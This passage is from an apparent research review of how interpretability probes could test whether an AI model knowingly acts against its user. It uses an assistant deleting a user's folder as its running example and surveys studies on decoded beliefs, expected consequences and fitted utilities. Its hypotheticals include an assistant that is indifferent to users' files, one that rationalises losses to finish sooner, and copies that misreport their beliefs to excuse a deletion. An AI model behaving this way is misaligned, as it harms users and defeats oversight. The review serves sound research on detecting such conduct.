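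They add that the payoff comparison does not depend on how the network works inside, because it compares what the model earned with what it could have earned by using the decoded estimate. The gap also appears when they use the belief the model states in words. When they traced the information through the network, they could still read the opponent's strategy and type from the later layers, where the model forms its action, so the information had not been lost in earlier layers.

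This is a good defence of the claim that the models waste information. The decoded-belief test needs a stronger defence, because it uses the belief to decide whether an action was an honest mistake. A person may have all the facts needed to see that a folder is precious without having put them together. Deleting the folder would then be careless, but it would not show that they knowingly acted against its owner. For Llama 3.1 70B in the two-action games, the stronger reply is the arithmetic above, which leaves almost no room for any belief to explain its choices. That reply would not work for games in which the best action depends heavily on the belief.

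### Newer models and explicit reasoning

Developers of closed models do not give outsiders access to activations, so Sobotka and colleagues used stated beliefs to test GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could reason in writing before answering, which mostly removed the label bias and slowed the decline in updating. GPT-5.4 mini answered without reasoning and leaned towards B, but responding optimally to its stated beliefs would have improved its payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games and 28.1% of three-action games.

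Other experiments also suggest that reasoning models are better at choosing the best action under a given belief. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, told models how deeply their opponent would reason and checked whether they chose the best reply. Reasoning models did so much more reliably than non-reasoning ones. In a game that required decimal arithmetic, widening the accepted margin of error from 5% to 10% often improved scores meaningfully, so some apparent failures were just calculation errors.

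*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) tested four recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on games designed so that each depth of reasoning leads to a different action. When the prompt described how the opponent reasoned, the models' actions closely matched the beliefs about the opponent that they stated in their written reasoning, and their errors came from reasoning too many or too few steps ahead. If actions match decoded beliefs as closely, a belief-action gap in such a model would be more surprising than one in Llama 3.1 70B, and better evidence that something other than incompetence contributed to it.

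However, reasoning brings back the timing problem from the maze experiment, because the belief can change after the probe reads it. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, followed a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model through repeated games in which each player can cooperate or defect. After each sentence of reasoning, they cut the text short and measured which type of opponent the model thought it faced and which action the model would take. The belief generally settled before the action. One type of opponent copied the model's previous move. In 94.6% of the rounds where the model ended up misidentifying this opponent, the model had identified it correctly earlier in its reasoning. A tester who decoded the belief too early would find a correct belief followed by a bad action, when the model had switched to a wrong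 belief and then acted on it.

### Comparing a fail with ordinary incompetence

People also fail this kind of test. In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal Form Games* (2008), volunteers played 14 games with three actions each and stated what they expected their opponents to do. On average, they failed to choose the best response to their stated beliefs in almost half of the games. *Equilibrium play and best response to (stated) beliefs in normal form games* (Rey-Biel, 2009) used a different set of games and found that 67.2% of actions were best responses. Wolff and Folli (2024) found that people contradict their stated beliefs more often when they are less certain of them, so a tester should expect more innocent failures when there is little evidence.

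The rate expected from chance also varies widely. In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) tested three small models with 12 to 14 billion parameters on five card, dice and board games. The models put 39% to 53% of their probability on best responses to their stated beliefs, compared with 36% to 38% for random choice. Some models played the same action whatever the situation. Kingston and colleagues recommend withholding the score in such cases, because any match between belief and action is a coincidence. They also caution that their two prompts described the opponent differently, which could explain some of the mismatches.

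A failed decoded-belief test is therefore weak evidence of a bad aim unless the tester knows how often the same model fails when it has no motive to choose the worse action. Suppose an assistant deletes folders against its decoded belief in 30% of cases. The tester could give it decisions with the same probabilities and payoffs but no connection to its task, such as which of two boxes to open, and vary the labels and their order. If it also fails 30% of those, the deletions show that it is bad at weighing risks. If it fails only 5% of them, and the extra failures with folders all help it finish its task sooner, being bad at weighing risks doesn't fully explain the deletions.

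## Can the consequences a model expects from each option be decoded?

Even if a tester knows what a model believes about the present, the decoded-belief test also needs to know what the model expected from every option, including those it rejected. In the folder example, deleting at a credence of 0.95 had a belief-action gap of 3, because it was worth 4.5 to the user and asking first was worth 7.5. But this assumes that the user will answer. If the assistant saw only a 60% chance of an answer, and expected the folder to stay put otherwise, asking would be worth

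0.6 × 7.5 − 0.4 × 2 = 3.7,

and deleting would be the best choice. The verdict depends on what the assistant expected from a question it never asked, and neither its action nor the outcome reveals that expectation.

The maze and game experiments avoided this problem because the experimenters knew the rules and could work out the consequences themselves. For a real assistant, the tester would have to decode the consequences the model expects. Recent experiments suggest that activations often contain information about which option is better. There is much weaker evidence that a probe can recover what a model expects from an option it rejects.

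### Forecasts, rankings and habits

A probe might find a forecast, such as "the files will be in the recycle bin". The tester can combine a forecast with the user's utilities to work out how good the option looked. A probe might instead find a ranking, such as "deleting is better than asking", which already has somebody's values mixed into it. The assistant might rank deletion first because it expects no answer, or because it doesn't mind losing the user's files. The test is supposed to distinguish these two reasons. Finally, a probe might find a habit that can produce sensible choices without any prediction, such as a learned tendency to delete old folders whenever a user wants more space.

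Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, points out that the same correct action can come from a model of how the world changes, from learned values or from a stored policy. Some systems fall in between, such as those that use a "successor representation", which stores predictions of which states tend to follow the current one. These systems can choose without simulating each path. An assistant might similarly have a stored expectation that users can recover deleted files. This would be enough for the decoded-belief test, which requires the assistant to have an expectation but not to have simulated the consequences step by step.

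Other research estimates how well a model expects to do overall. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) predicts a model's reward from its activations during training, and *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for neurons that encode the expected reward. These methods give one estimate for the current situation, averaged over whatever the model might do next, so they can't compare deleting with asking. A tester could add each option to a separate copy of the conversation and repeat the estimate, but that would measure what the model expects after seeing the option taken, which may differ from what it expects while choosing.

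### Ranking moves and products

*Represented but Not Used* decoded the value of individual options. It tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B in two settings. In one, the model has 24 steps to cross a 5×5 grid and reach a goal. At each step it sees only the four cells next to it, and the prompt lists everything it has seen so far. In the other, a simulated online shop (WebShop), the model receives a shopping request and has 15 steps to search, click on products and buy one. Its reward, from 0 to 1, depends on how well the purchase matches the request.

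The models did poorly, reaching the goal on 13% to 58% of grids and earning an average shopping reward of 0.25 to 0.51. They often failed on the grid even though the map could usually be decoded from their activations. Linear probes correctly identified all 25 cells as free, blocked or unseen in 72% to 80% of cases, whereas guessing each cell's most common status never got the whole map right.

To train a probe for value, the researchers scored each move on the grid by counting the steps that would remain on the shortest route afterward, treating unseen cells as free. The value was the negative of this count, so if moving up would leave 3 steps and moving right would leave 5 because of a wall, the values were −3 and −5. A linear probe predicted the values of all four moves from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

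WebShop has no map from which to calculate the best route. When the model was about to click on a product, the researchers took its preferred product and up to two others that it sometimes chose. They let the model continue 40 times from each one and used the average reward as that product's value. They left out searches because a model can type anything into the search box. The probe used the activations at two products' identifiers in the prompt to predict which product had the higher value.

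The researchers compared the probes with simple rules that use no activations. For the grid, they used Manhattan distance, which counts the rows and columns between a cell and the goal and ignores walls. For WebShop, they used TF-IDF, which scores a product by the words it shares with the request and gives rarer words more weight. The grid probe still ranked moves well when a known wall made Manhattan distance misleading. In WebShop, TF-IDF alone was a strong predictor.

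The table compares the probe's top choice with the model's own.

| Setting and model | Both right | Only the model right | Only the probe right | Both wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 39.6% | 1.8% | 58.3% | 0.3% |
| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 62.2% | 0.1% | 37.5% | 0.2% |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 64.0% | 0.2% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | 8.3% | 43.9% | 7.4% |
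| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 42.5% | 12.7% | 39.8% | 5.0% |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 40.4% | 9.5% | 39.8% | 10.3% |

The probe was right and the model wrong on 34.2% to 58.3% of grid states and 39.8% to 43.9% of WebShop states. The researchers conclude that models can represent the values of their options without reliably using them to choose. Changing the activations along the probe's direction had little consistent effect on the models' choices.

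In WebShop, the models' choices were right only 49% to 55% of the time, about as often as a coin toss between two products. The models may have chosen badly, but averages over 40 runs are noisy, and the researchers kept every pair of products whose averages differed at all, so some of the apparent mistakes may be choices between nearly equal products. The decoded-belief test would not count these as errors if its tolerance were large enough, whereas in the table, choosing a slightly worse product counts as just as wrong as choosing a useless one.

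### The correct value or the model's own forecast?

In both settings, the researchers supplied the value labels, so the probes learned to predict the correct value of each option, which may not have been the value the model expected. The grid probes were right at least about 98% of the time, including in most of the cases where the model chose badly. This could be because the activations encoded the correct values but the model didn't use them, or because the activations encoded the map in a form that let the probe compute the values itself.

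The researchers take the probe's success with detours as evidence that the model computes values internally. This is reasonable because a linear probe probably can't calculate a shortest route from a bare list of cells, so the network must have done some of the calculation. However, Manhattan distance is only one possible shortcut. A harder comparison would be to train the same probe on the raw map, or on activations from a network with random weights.

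The labels also assume that all unseen cells are free, which the model may not believe. The models were instructed not to assume that an unseen cell is either free or blocked. Say the goal is three steps away through an unseen cell and seven steps away by a route known to be clear. If the agent tries the short route and has to turn back after one step, it will need nine steps in total. The long route is therefore better on average if the chance of a blockage is above 2/3. A model that believed the chance was that high would be right to take the long route, but the label would count this as a mistake.

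The WebShop labels have a similar problem, because they measure what happened when the model continued shopping. Qwen2.5-32B bought something in only 51.5% of its attempts, so if it expected to complete every purchase, its forecasts would differ from the labels.

A tester could separate a model's forecast from the truth by giving the model a false expectation. For example, the tester could tell some copies of an assistant that deleted files go to a recycle bin and tell others that deletion is permanent, while the computer treats the files the same way for both groups. If the assistant believes what it is told, a probe that reads its forecast should give different answers for the two groups. The probe would also have to beat a baseline trained on the text of the instructions, because that text differs between the groups.

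The chess network Leela Chess Zero has one output that picks a move and another that predicts the result of the game, so its choices can also be compared with its own predictions. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the move-picking output to the network's earlier layers. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer picked the winning move but the network chose a different one. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the network predicted a better result from the position after the winning move than from the one after the move it chose.

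Getting this figure did not require training a probe on correct answers. But the predictions are for the positions after each move, so they show how the network evaluates a consequence when given the resulting position as input. The network may not have made the same prediction while choosing a move.

Most of the winning moves began or continued a line that sacrificed material, and in 68.3% of the puzzles the network played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that a learned preference for safe play overrode the solution in the last layers. When they ran the search used in training on these puzzles, it gave the winning move 93.1% of the weight on average, so the training objective would have favoured that move. The mismatch came from a habit rather than a different aim, as with Llama's preference for the letter A.

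### Evidence of looking ahead

If a network weighs its options by their consequences, disrupting what it expects from one option should affect its choice of another. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested this on Leela with 609 puzzles that had two good lines of play and on which the network was about evenly split between them. Cruz replaced the activations for one square with those from a slightly altered board. When one line's third move would land on that square, the network often became more likely to start the other line. The later consequences of a line it might reject therefore seemed to affect its choice, although Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

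*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. One bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent has no explicit model of how the game works. For each square, a linear probe on the agent's activations predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. This probe did far better than one trained on the board itself. In one example, the decoded plan began with an obvious route and switched to a longer one when the obvious route proved impossible.

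The labels in this experiment came from what the agent went on to do, even when that was unwise, so they are closer to the agent's own expectations than labels based on shortest routes. But the agent carries out only one plan, so its behaviour can't provide labels for what it expected from the plans it dropped.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's activations contain information about answers it doesn't give. The researchers trained small language models to find a path between two nodes in a network of numbered nodes. Each puzzle had two correct paths and one incorrect decoy, and the three shared no intermediate nodes. When a model answered with one of the correct paths, the researchers measured how much its earlier activations revealed about the other two paths. With standard training, the activations carried 7.60 times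 as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy when paths were short, and 1.45 times as much when they were long.

The prompt contained the links for all three paths, so a model that only stored the prompt should have kept about as much information about the decoy. The difference is good evidence that the models processed the alternatives. However, the measure is an average over many puzzles and can't show what a model expected in any one of them. The models also kept less information about the bad path, and a tester will often need to know what a model expected from an option it thought was bad.

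A probe can also decode a model's future output when the model hasn't planned anything. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the later numbers, but producing them takes no planning. They count a representation of a future word as planning only if it causes the model to write that word and also shapes the words before it. They found such planning over very short distances. When Qwen-3 14B was about to call someone "an accountant", it already had a representation of "accountant" that helped it choose "an" over "a". In rhyming couplets, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead.

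If a probe decodes "the folder will be gone" just before an assistant issues a deletion command, the probe may only be detecting the command, rather than a forecast the assistant used to choose it.

### Decoding the path not taken

Sion tried to decode where a rejected option would have led. Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, read the rules of a small branching world and answered with one letter, A or B. Each action led to a chain of states with arbitrary names, ending in a reward. Just before the model answered, Sion used a probe to predict which of six candidate states came second on the branch the model was about to reject. The worlds came in pairs with the same best action but a different rejected branch, and a prediction counted as a success only if the probe was right in both. Independent random guesses would succeed 1/36 of the time, or about 0.028.

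Sion fixed the method in advance and ran it once on 293 new pairs. The probe scored 0.020. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, scored 0.195, so it predicted the rejected path better than the probe did. An earlier version of the task was even easier to solve without tracing a path, because in all 300 pilot worlds the correct answer was the state with the lowest reward printed in the prompt.

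The probe was part of the problem. It had to match activations to state names, and it couldn't reliably identify even names that the prompt linked directly to the chosen action. Sion then represented each name by the model's activations when processing that name in the prompt, which raised the score for the rejected path to 0.688 in exploratory tests.

But the new probe could succeed without decoding anything about the rejected path. Only two states in each world were two steps from the start, one on each branch, so a decoder that identified the state on the chosen branch could get the other by elimination. Sion built a decoder that did this, and it scored 0.818.

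The same thing could happen with an assistant that always either deletes a folder or asks about it. If a probe has learned from its training examples what usually follows each action, it only needs to detect that the assistant is about to delete the folder. It can then output "the user will receive a question" as the expected result of asking, the rejected option, whatever the assistant expected.

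Sion redesigned the worlds to prevent this. Each branch now forked into two equally long paths, one to a reward and one to a dead end. The two worlds in a pair had the same chosen action and candidate names, but on the rejected branch, the path that led to the reward in one world led to the dead end in the other. In the main condition, the lines that differed came after the relevant names, so the model's activations at those names were identical in both worlds. A decoder that used only these activations and the chosen action would give the same answer in both worlds and be right in only one, for an accuracy of 0.5.

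The scoring also had to change. A probe with no information would get both worlds right a quarter of the time if it guessed independently in each, but half of the time if it always switched its answer between them. Sion therefore scored each world separately and compared the accuracy with 0.5.

The probe scored 0.521, with a p-value of 0.18, so a probe with no information would do at least this well about 18% of the time. The same method worked on easier targets. It identified the first state on the chosen branch from twelve candidates with 0.886 accuracy, and the path that continued the chosen branch with 0.756 accuracy.

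### Why the null result does not prove absence

These controls show that the method could read some information about the future, but not that it would detect every expectation about a rejected path. The probe used activations from one layer, so it could have missed information elsewhere in the network or in a form it couldn't read. The 95% interval ran from 0.480 to 0.557, so the result is also compatible with a small effect. Sion estimated that a new test with about 600 groups of worlds would have about a 35% chance of detecting an advantage as small as the one observed, and decided not to run it.

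Accuracy on the rejected path also depended on the order of the prompt. It rose to 0.703 when the lines that differed came before the candidate names, so some information about the rejected path could be decoded, at least in this condition. The activations at the names could now differ between the two worlds, but decoders that used only those activations and the chosen action did no better than chance. The probe's advantage seems to have come from combining the activations at the names with those just before the answer.

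The chosen path was easier to decode than the rejected one, but the conditions were not matched, and Sion treats the difference as a hypothesis for future work. If the difference is real, a tester would know more about the option a model took than about the alternatives. That would be a problem because the belief-action gap can't be calculated from the chosen option alone.

Sion's result is compatible with that of *Represented but Not Used*, which decoded how good each option was rather than what would happen if the model took it. Linear probes could also decode the difference between the rewards in Sion's original worlds, with a score of about 0.93. A model may represent how good each option is without representing the path behind that value in a form that can be decoded.

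A tester could ask a copy of the model what would have happened under each option, but the answer might show only what the model can work out when asked. Sion notes that a model may report that an alternative path exists without having simulated it while deciding. For example, an assistant might delete a folder without considering whether its user would reply, then put the chance of a reply at 60% when asked. By the calculation at the start, that answer would excuse the deletion, although the assistant had no such expectation when it acted.

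## Whose utility should the test use, and can it be decoded?

A tester who knows what an assistant expected from each option still has to decide how good those outcomes were, and by whose standards. There are three candidates:

- The actual utility: how much the user really values each outcome.
- The perceived utility: how much the assistant thinks the user values each outcome.
- The fitted utility: the values that best explain the assistant's own choices.

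### One deletion, three utilities

In the folder example, the assistant has a credence of 0.95 that the folder is unused. Deleting it is worth 4.5 to the user, and asking first is worth 7.5 after subtracting 2 for the interruption. Suppose three assistants with this credence all delete the folder.

The misinformed assistant sincerely thinks that this user hates interruptions, and puts the cost of one at 8. Asking would then be worth 9.5 − 8 = 1.5, so deleting looks better. The indifferent assistant knows exactly what the user wants but doesn't care about lost files. The clumsy assistant understands the user and normally does what they want, but slipped this time. The same deletion has these belief-action gaps:

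| Assistant | Actual utility | Perceived utility | Fitted utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misinformed | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Indifferent | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Clumsy | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The last column assumes that the tester fits the utility to each assistant's choices for many users, and that the misinformed assistant understands nearly all of those users. If the tester used only that assistant's choices for this user, the fitted utility would reflect the assistant's mistake, and the deletion would pass in that column too.

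The perceived utility is best for judging whether an assistant is trying to serve its user. Under it, the misinformed assistant passes and the indifferent one fails, which fits Christiano's view that an AI can be aligned and still buy apples for someone who prefers oranges. With the actual utility, a tester can judge whether the choice was good for the user given what the assistant believed about the folder. A tester needs both because the remedies differ. Someone can tell the misinformed assistant that interruptions are fine, but the indifferent assistant already knows. The perceived utility can also be too lenient, since an assistant might convince itself that users don't mind losing files whenever that belief lets it finish sooner.

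### Fitting a utility to a model's moves

Okcu and colleagues went furthest in combining decoded beliefs with values, and they used a fitted utility. GPT-OSS-20B, the model from the maze experiment, had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a fixed 9×9 grid. The prompt showed the whole grid and whether the model had the key, but no earlier moves. There were 142 valid states, each combining the agent's position, the key and the door. The researchers recorded 200 runs containing 3,194 decisions. They also made the model choose a move without reasoning, to compare its choices and activations before and after reasoning.

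They estimated the model's values with one-step inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring what an agent values from the choices it makes, and the one-step version considers only the state that each move leads to next. It works as follows:

1. Average the activations from every time the agent was in state s. This gives a list of numbers, φ(s).
2. Give the state a score g(s) = θ·φ(s), which is a weighted sum with the same weights θ for every state.
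3. Assume that the model picks each move with probability proportional to exp(g(s′)), where s′ is the state the move leads to.
4. Adjust θ until these probabilities match the model's actual moves as closely as possible.

For example, if moving right leads to a state with a score of 2 and the other three moves lead to states with a score of 0, the model should move right with probability e² / (e² + 3), or about 0.71.

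On states left out of the fit, the scores predicted 29.2% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45.2% after. Guessing randomly among the four directions would get 25% right. But before reasoning, the model chose some directions much more often than others, so always guessing the most common one would beat 25% and might beat 29.2%.

Some of these errors are unavoidable, because the model picks its moves partly at random and several moves can be equally good. However, in a sample of 1,276 decisions, the move the model favoured at various points in its reasoning was on a shortest route 76.7% of the time. An assumed utility that rewards reaching the goal might therefore describe the model's preferences better than the fitted utility does.

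As a control, the researchers fitted the same kind of utility to the best moves instead of the model's own. In a separate experiment on a grid with four rooms, this raised the prediction accuracy from 45.4% to 96.0%. They conclude that the activations contain a cleaner ranking of moves than the model's behaviour does. But the method may be flexible enough to predict well even if the activations contain no such ranking. In the main grid, φ(s) contains 8,640 numbers and there are only 142 states, so the weights could give each state almost any score. Leaving out a state is also a weak check, because its neighbours are usually next to other states that remain in the fit. The method could learn from the best moves how far each cell is from the goal, even if φ(s) only identified the cell.

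### What happened to the gap

Okcu and colleagues then combined the scores with the decoded beliefs to calculate the belief-action gap and the value of perfect information, which add up to the expected regret. These are the averages over all 3,194 decisions:

| Quantity | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information, I | 0.214 | 0.314 |
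| Expected regret, Δ | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Entropy of the decoded belief | 1.494 | 2.085 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted the decoded beliefs better, although those beliefs had become more diffuse. On states the probe had not seen in training, its top prediction was the agent's exact position 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. The gap between the moves and the decoded beliefs also fell, from 0.514 to 0.288, in the 2,465 decisions where every probe was right both before and after reasoning, so probe errors can't fully explain the better fit.

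The researchers conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs sharper. That is plausible, but a diffuse belief can also shrink the gap by itself. Suppose moving towards the goal is worth 1 and moving away from it is worth −1. If the model moves left when the probe assigns probability 1 to the goal being on the right, the gap is 2. If the probe assigns equal probability to left and right, both moves have an expected utility of 0, so the same move leaves no gap.

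The researchers also fitted separate utilities before and after reasoning, so a score of 1 need not mean the same in both. Dividing R by Δ removes the units, and shows that the belief-action gap fell from 69% of the expected regret before reasoning to 46% after. The improvement therefore doesn't depend on the units, but some of it may come from the more diffuse beliefs.

Even a gap of zero would not show that the model was serving anyone. If a model always walked away from the goal, the fit would give higher scores to states farther from the goal, and every move would look like a good choice. The indifferent assistant passes for the same reason, since its fitted utility gives no weight to lost files. A fitted utility measures coherence, which is how well a single set of values accounts for all the choices. To learn whether the model serves the user, a tester would have to compare those values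 with the user's.

### Comparing fitted values with stated ones

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, made such comparisons on the four diagnostic tasks from their earlier work. From each model's stated probabilities and its decisions to diagnose a condition, rule it out or defer, they worked out the penalties for a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral that best explained the decisions. For example, a model that diagnoses the condition when its stated probability is above 0.9, and otherwise defers, acts as if the penalty for deferring is a tenth of the penalty for a false alarm, because it switches between the two options at the point where a diagnosis has a 0.1 chance of being wrong.

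The fitted costs matched between 61% and 82% of decisions, depending on the model. When the researchers asked the models which costs they would use, the costs they stated matched only 24% to 58%. Asking a model about its values would therefore be a poor guide to its choices. But a good match from fitted costs isn't always evidence of a sophisticated aim, because some models deferred almost every time on some tasks, which a very low cost of deferring easily explains.

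Yamin and colleagues also told the models which costs to use. The fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, but some moved too little, some too far and some the wrong way. Telling the models the correct probability unexpectedly made them defer less, as if the cost of deferring had risen. The decoded-belief test treats beliefs and values as separate inputs, but here a change intended to affect only the beliefs also changed the values that best explained the decisions.

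Smolin and Wilder inferred beliefs from models' answers and used them to predict the models' choices under stated costs or bets. The predictions were accurate for the most capable models, even for types of question left out when fitting the statistical model, but much worse for weaker models.

### What choices cannot reveal

A fitted utility depends on the accuracy of the beliefs used to fit it. If the model that diagnoses at a stated probability of 0.9 really has a credence of 0.95, deferring is a twentieth as bad as a false alarm rather than a tenth. Yamin and colleagues added random errors averaging about 10% to the stated probabilities, and the typical cost ratios changed by at most 2.5%. This is reassuring about random errors, but a consistently overconfident probe would bias the ratios in one direction.

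Choices also don't fix the scale of a utility. Under the softmax rule, doubling every utility and doubling the noise leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged. A tester might learn from the data that a model treats a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, but not how bad it treats either one on an absolute scale. A tolerance of 1 unit therefore means little for a fitted utility unless the tester sets the scale, for example by measuring utility relative to the disutility of one interruption.

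It is also hard to tell from a fitted utility whether the model values something as a means or as an end. In Okcu and colleagues' grid, the agent always needed the key to reach the goal, so a high score for holding the key could mean that the model valued the key itself or only the goal. In Arghal and colleagues' mazes, the same model often went after useless keys, which suggests that the distinction matters. A utility fitted only to grids with locked doors could make wrong predictions on a grid without them.

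Finally, the method has to assume something about how well the agent plans, as the paper on Occam's razor argued. Okcu and colleagues assume that the model usually moves to the neighbouring state it values most. If the model instead moves right out of habit, the fit may give higher scores to states on the right.

A tester can avoid these problems by stating the costs in the prompt, as Sun and colleagues did, but still has to find out whether the model adopts those costs.

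### Preferences in activations

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for utilities inside language models. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They fitted a single utility function to each model's choices, and the fit was better for larger models. The largest models had circular preferences (preferring x to y, y to z and z to x) less than 1% of the time. Linear probes could predict the fitted utilities from the activations, and were more accurate in larger models.

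Some of the fitted values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States. But most of these choices were stated preferences between hypothetical outcomes. In a separate test with open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time.

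Later work questions how far such utilities generalise. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The models' preferences stayed in broadly the same order, but the rates at which they traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of 2.47. The decoded-belief test needs these rates. In the folder example, dividing the user's loss by 2.47 would reduce it from 100 to about 40, where deleting is as good as asking.

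*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) tested whether models' preferences respond sensibly when an outcome gets better. If a model prefers a cleaner river to a new stadium, it should also prefer an even cleaner river to the stadium. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from weakest to strongest, and compared them with 30 fixed alternatives. In 41.3% of cases without reasoning and 58.6% with it, GPT-5.4's preference for the outcome never fell as the outcome improved. The test is strict, because one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure, but the results still show that a utility can fit one set of choices well and mispredict slightly different ones.

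Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences motivate them. They fitted utilities to seven models' choices, and these utilities predicted new choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition, and said that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the text written for the model's favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Texts that the models wrote after being told to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons.

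The preferences could still be meaningful despite this result. An assistant that serves its user should write an equally good essay whatever cause the prize money supports, even if it has strong preferences. But the result does mean we can't assume that a utility fitted to forced choices also governs a model's other decisions.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out whichever task they chose. The models tended to avoid questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. The researchers estimated that a model would choose such a question over an otherwise similar one only about one time in seven. This preference plausibly conflicts with users' interests, since people often need unwelcome answers. However, the models disagreed somewhat about which questions belonged in this category, and a model that chooses an easier question when offered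 one won't necessarily dodge a question from a user.

### Whose preferences does a probe read?

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict which tasks a model would choose. On Gemma 3 27B, the probe's predictions correlated at 0.87 with the fitted utilities of new tasks, and at 0.83 when the tasks were on topics it had not seen in training. When the model chose between two tasks, adding the probe's direction to one task's activations and subtracting it from the other's could almost completely determine which one the model picked.

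The probe's scores also changed with the role the model was playing. The probe normally scored harmless tasks above harmful ones, but it scored harmful tasks higher when a prompt gave the model an evil persona. A baseline trained on another network's encoding of the same text did not reverse, which suggests that the probe measures more than the content of the task. A tester therefore has to measure a model's preferences in the same role and setting as the decision being judged.

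The same probe also distinguished true statements from false ones, although Gilg and colleagues trained it only on preferences. This suggests that it partly measures a general sense of good and bad. If truth and preference overlap in the activations, a probe for "the folder is unused" may give a higher reading because the assistant would like that to be true. A tester could check for this with decisions where the assistant's preferred answer is false.

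Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, showed that such signals can affect a choice without appearing in the text. They found a "valence" direction by comparing activations from passages about pleasant and unpleasant states. Models then read descriptions of two meaningless zones, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". While a model processed the text about one zone, the researchers added the direction to its activations. They stopped adding it before asking the model to choose a zone, but the model kept its stored computations from the earlier text. In five of the seven models, a more positive signal reliably made the model more likely to choose that zone, even though the words were identical in every condition.

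The researchers created these preferences artificially, so the experiment doesn't show what the models value on their own. The effect was about as strong when the text described somebody else's visit to the zone, so the models seem to have stored the signal as a fact about the zone rather than a memory of their own experience. The experiment suggests that, in the decoded-belief test, a tester who reads only the prompt and the model's reasoning could miss part of what made an option attractive.

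### Decoding what the model thinks its user wants

All these probes concern the model's own preferences. Perceived utility is harder to decode because a probe has to distinguish what the model thinks its user wants from what the model itself would choose. Two studies have decoded related information.

*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) tried to decode a user's intent from the activations of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small language model. In each of 120 prompts, the user wanted the model either to "evaluate" something or to "recognize" it. The probe read the activations at a token in a closing passage that was the same for both intents, so it couldn't succeed by detecting that token. It predicted the intent much better than a baseline that used only the words in the prompt, and it still worked when both kinds of prompt contained an explicit instruction. The paper concludes that models represent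 what a user means more reliably than they act on it, which would mean that some failures to do what users want aren't misunderstandings.

*Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained decoders to read an assistant's beliefs about its user, for example that the user is paranoid. The decoders did better than asking the assistant directly and worked in new contexts. They could help a tester find mistaken beliefs about a user that lead the assistant to misjudge what the user wants.

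Neither method produces a utility. We can know that a user wants a blunt evaluation without knowing how many interruptions they would accept to avoid losing their tax records. A tester could get numbers by asking a copy of the assistant whether this user would prefer a guaranteed interruption or a small chance of losing the records. The actual utility assigns a disutility of 2 to an interruption and 100 to losing the records, so the two options are equally bad when the chance of loss is 2%. The misinformed assistant, which assigns an interruption a disutility of 8, should put this point at 8%.

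The tester could collect many such answers, fit a utility to them and train a probe to predict it. The training cases should include users whose wishes conflict with the assistant's preferences, such as those who want to hear an uncomfortable truth, because otherwise the probe might learn to predict the assistant's own preferences instead. As with forecasts, the tester could check the probe by telling different copies different things about the user. This method would still depend on honest answers from the copies, at least in training. For example, an assistant that wanted to excuse a deletion could claim to think its user hates interruptions.

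## Does the model act on what the probe reads?

Suppose a tester trains a probe on thousands of folders, labelling each one "unused" or "needed" according to the facts. The probe learns to predict those facts from whatever relevant information the activations contain. An assistant might delete a needed folder because it mistook it for an unused one, even though its activations still contained the clues it overlooked. The probe would output "needed", and the tester would wrongly conclude that the assistant had knowingly deleted somebody's files.

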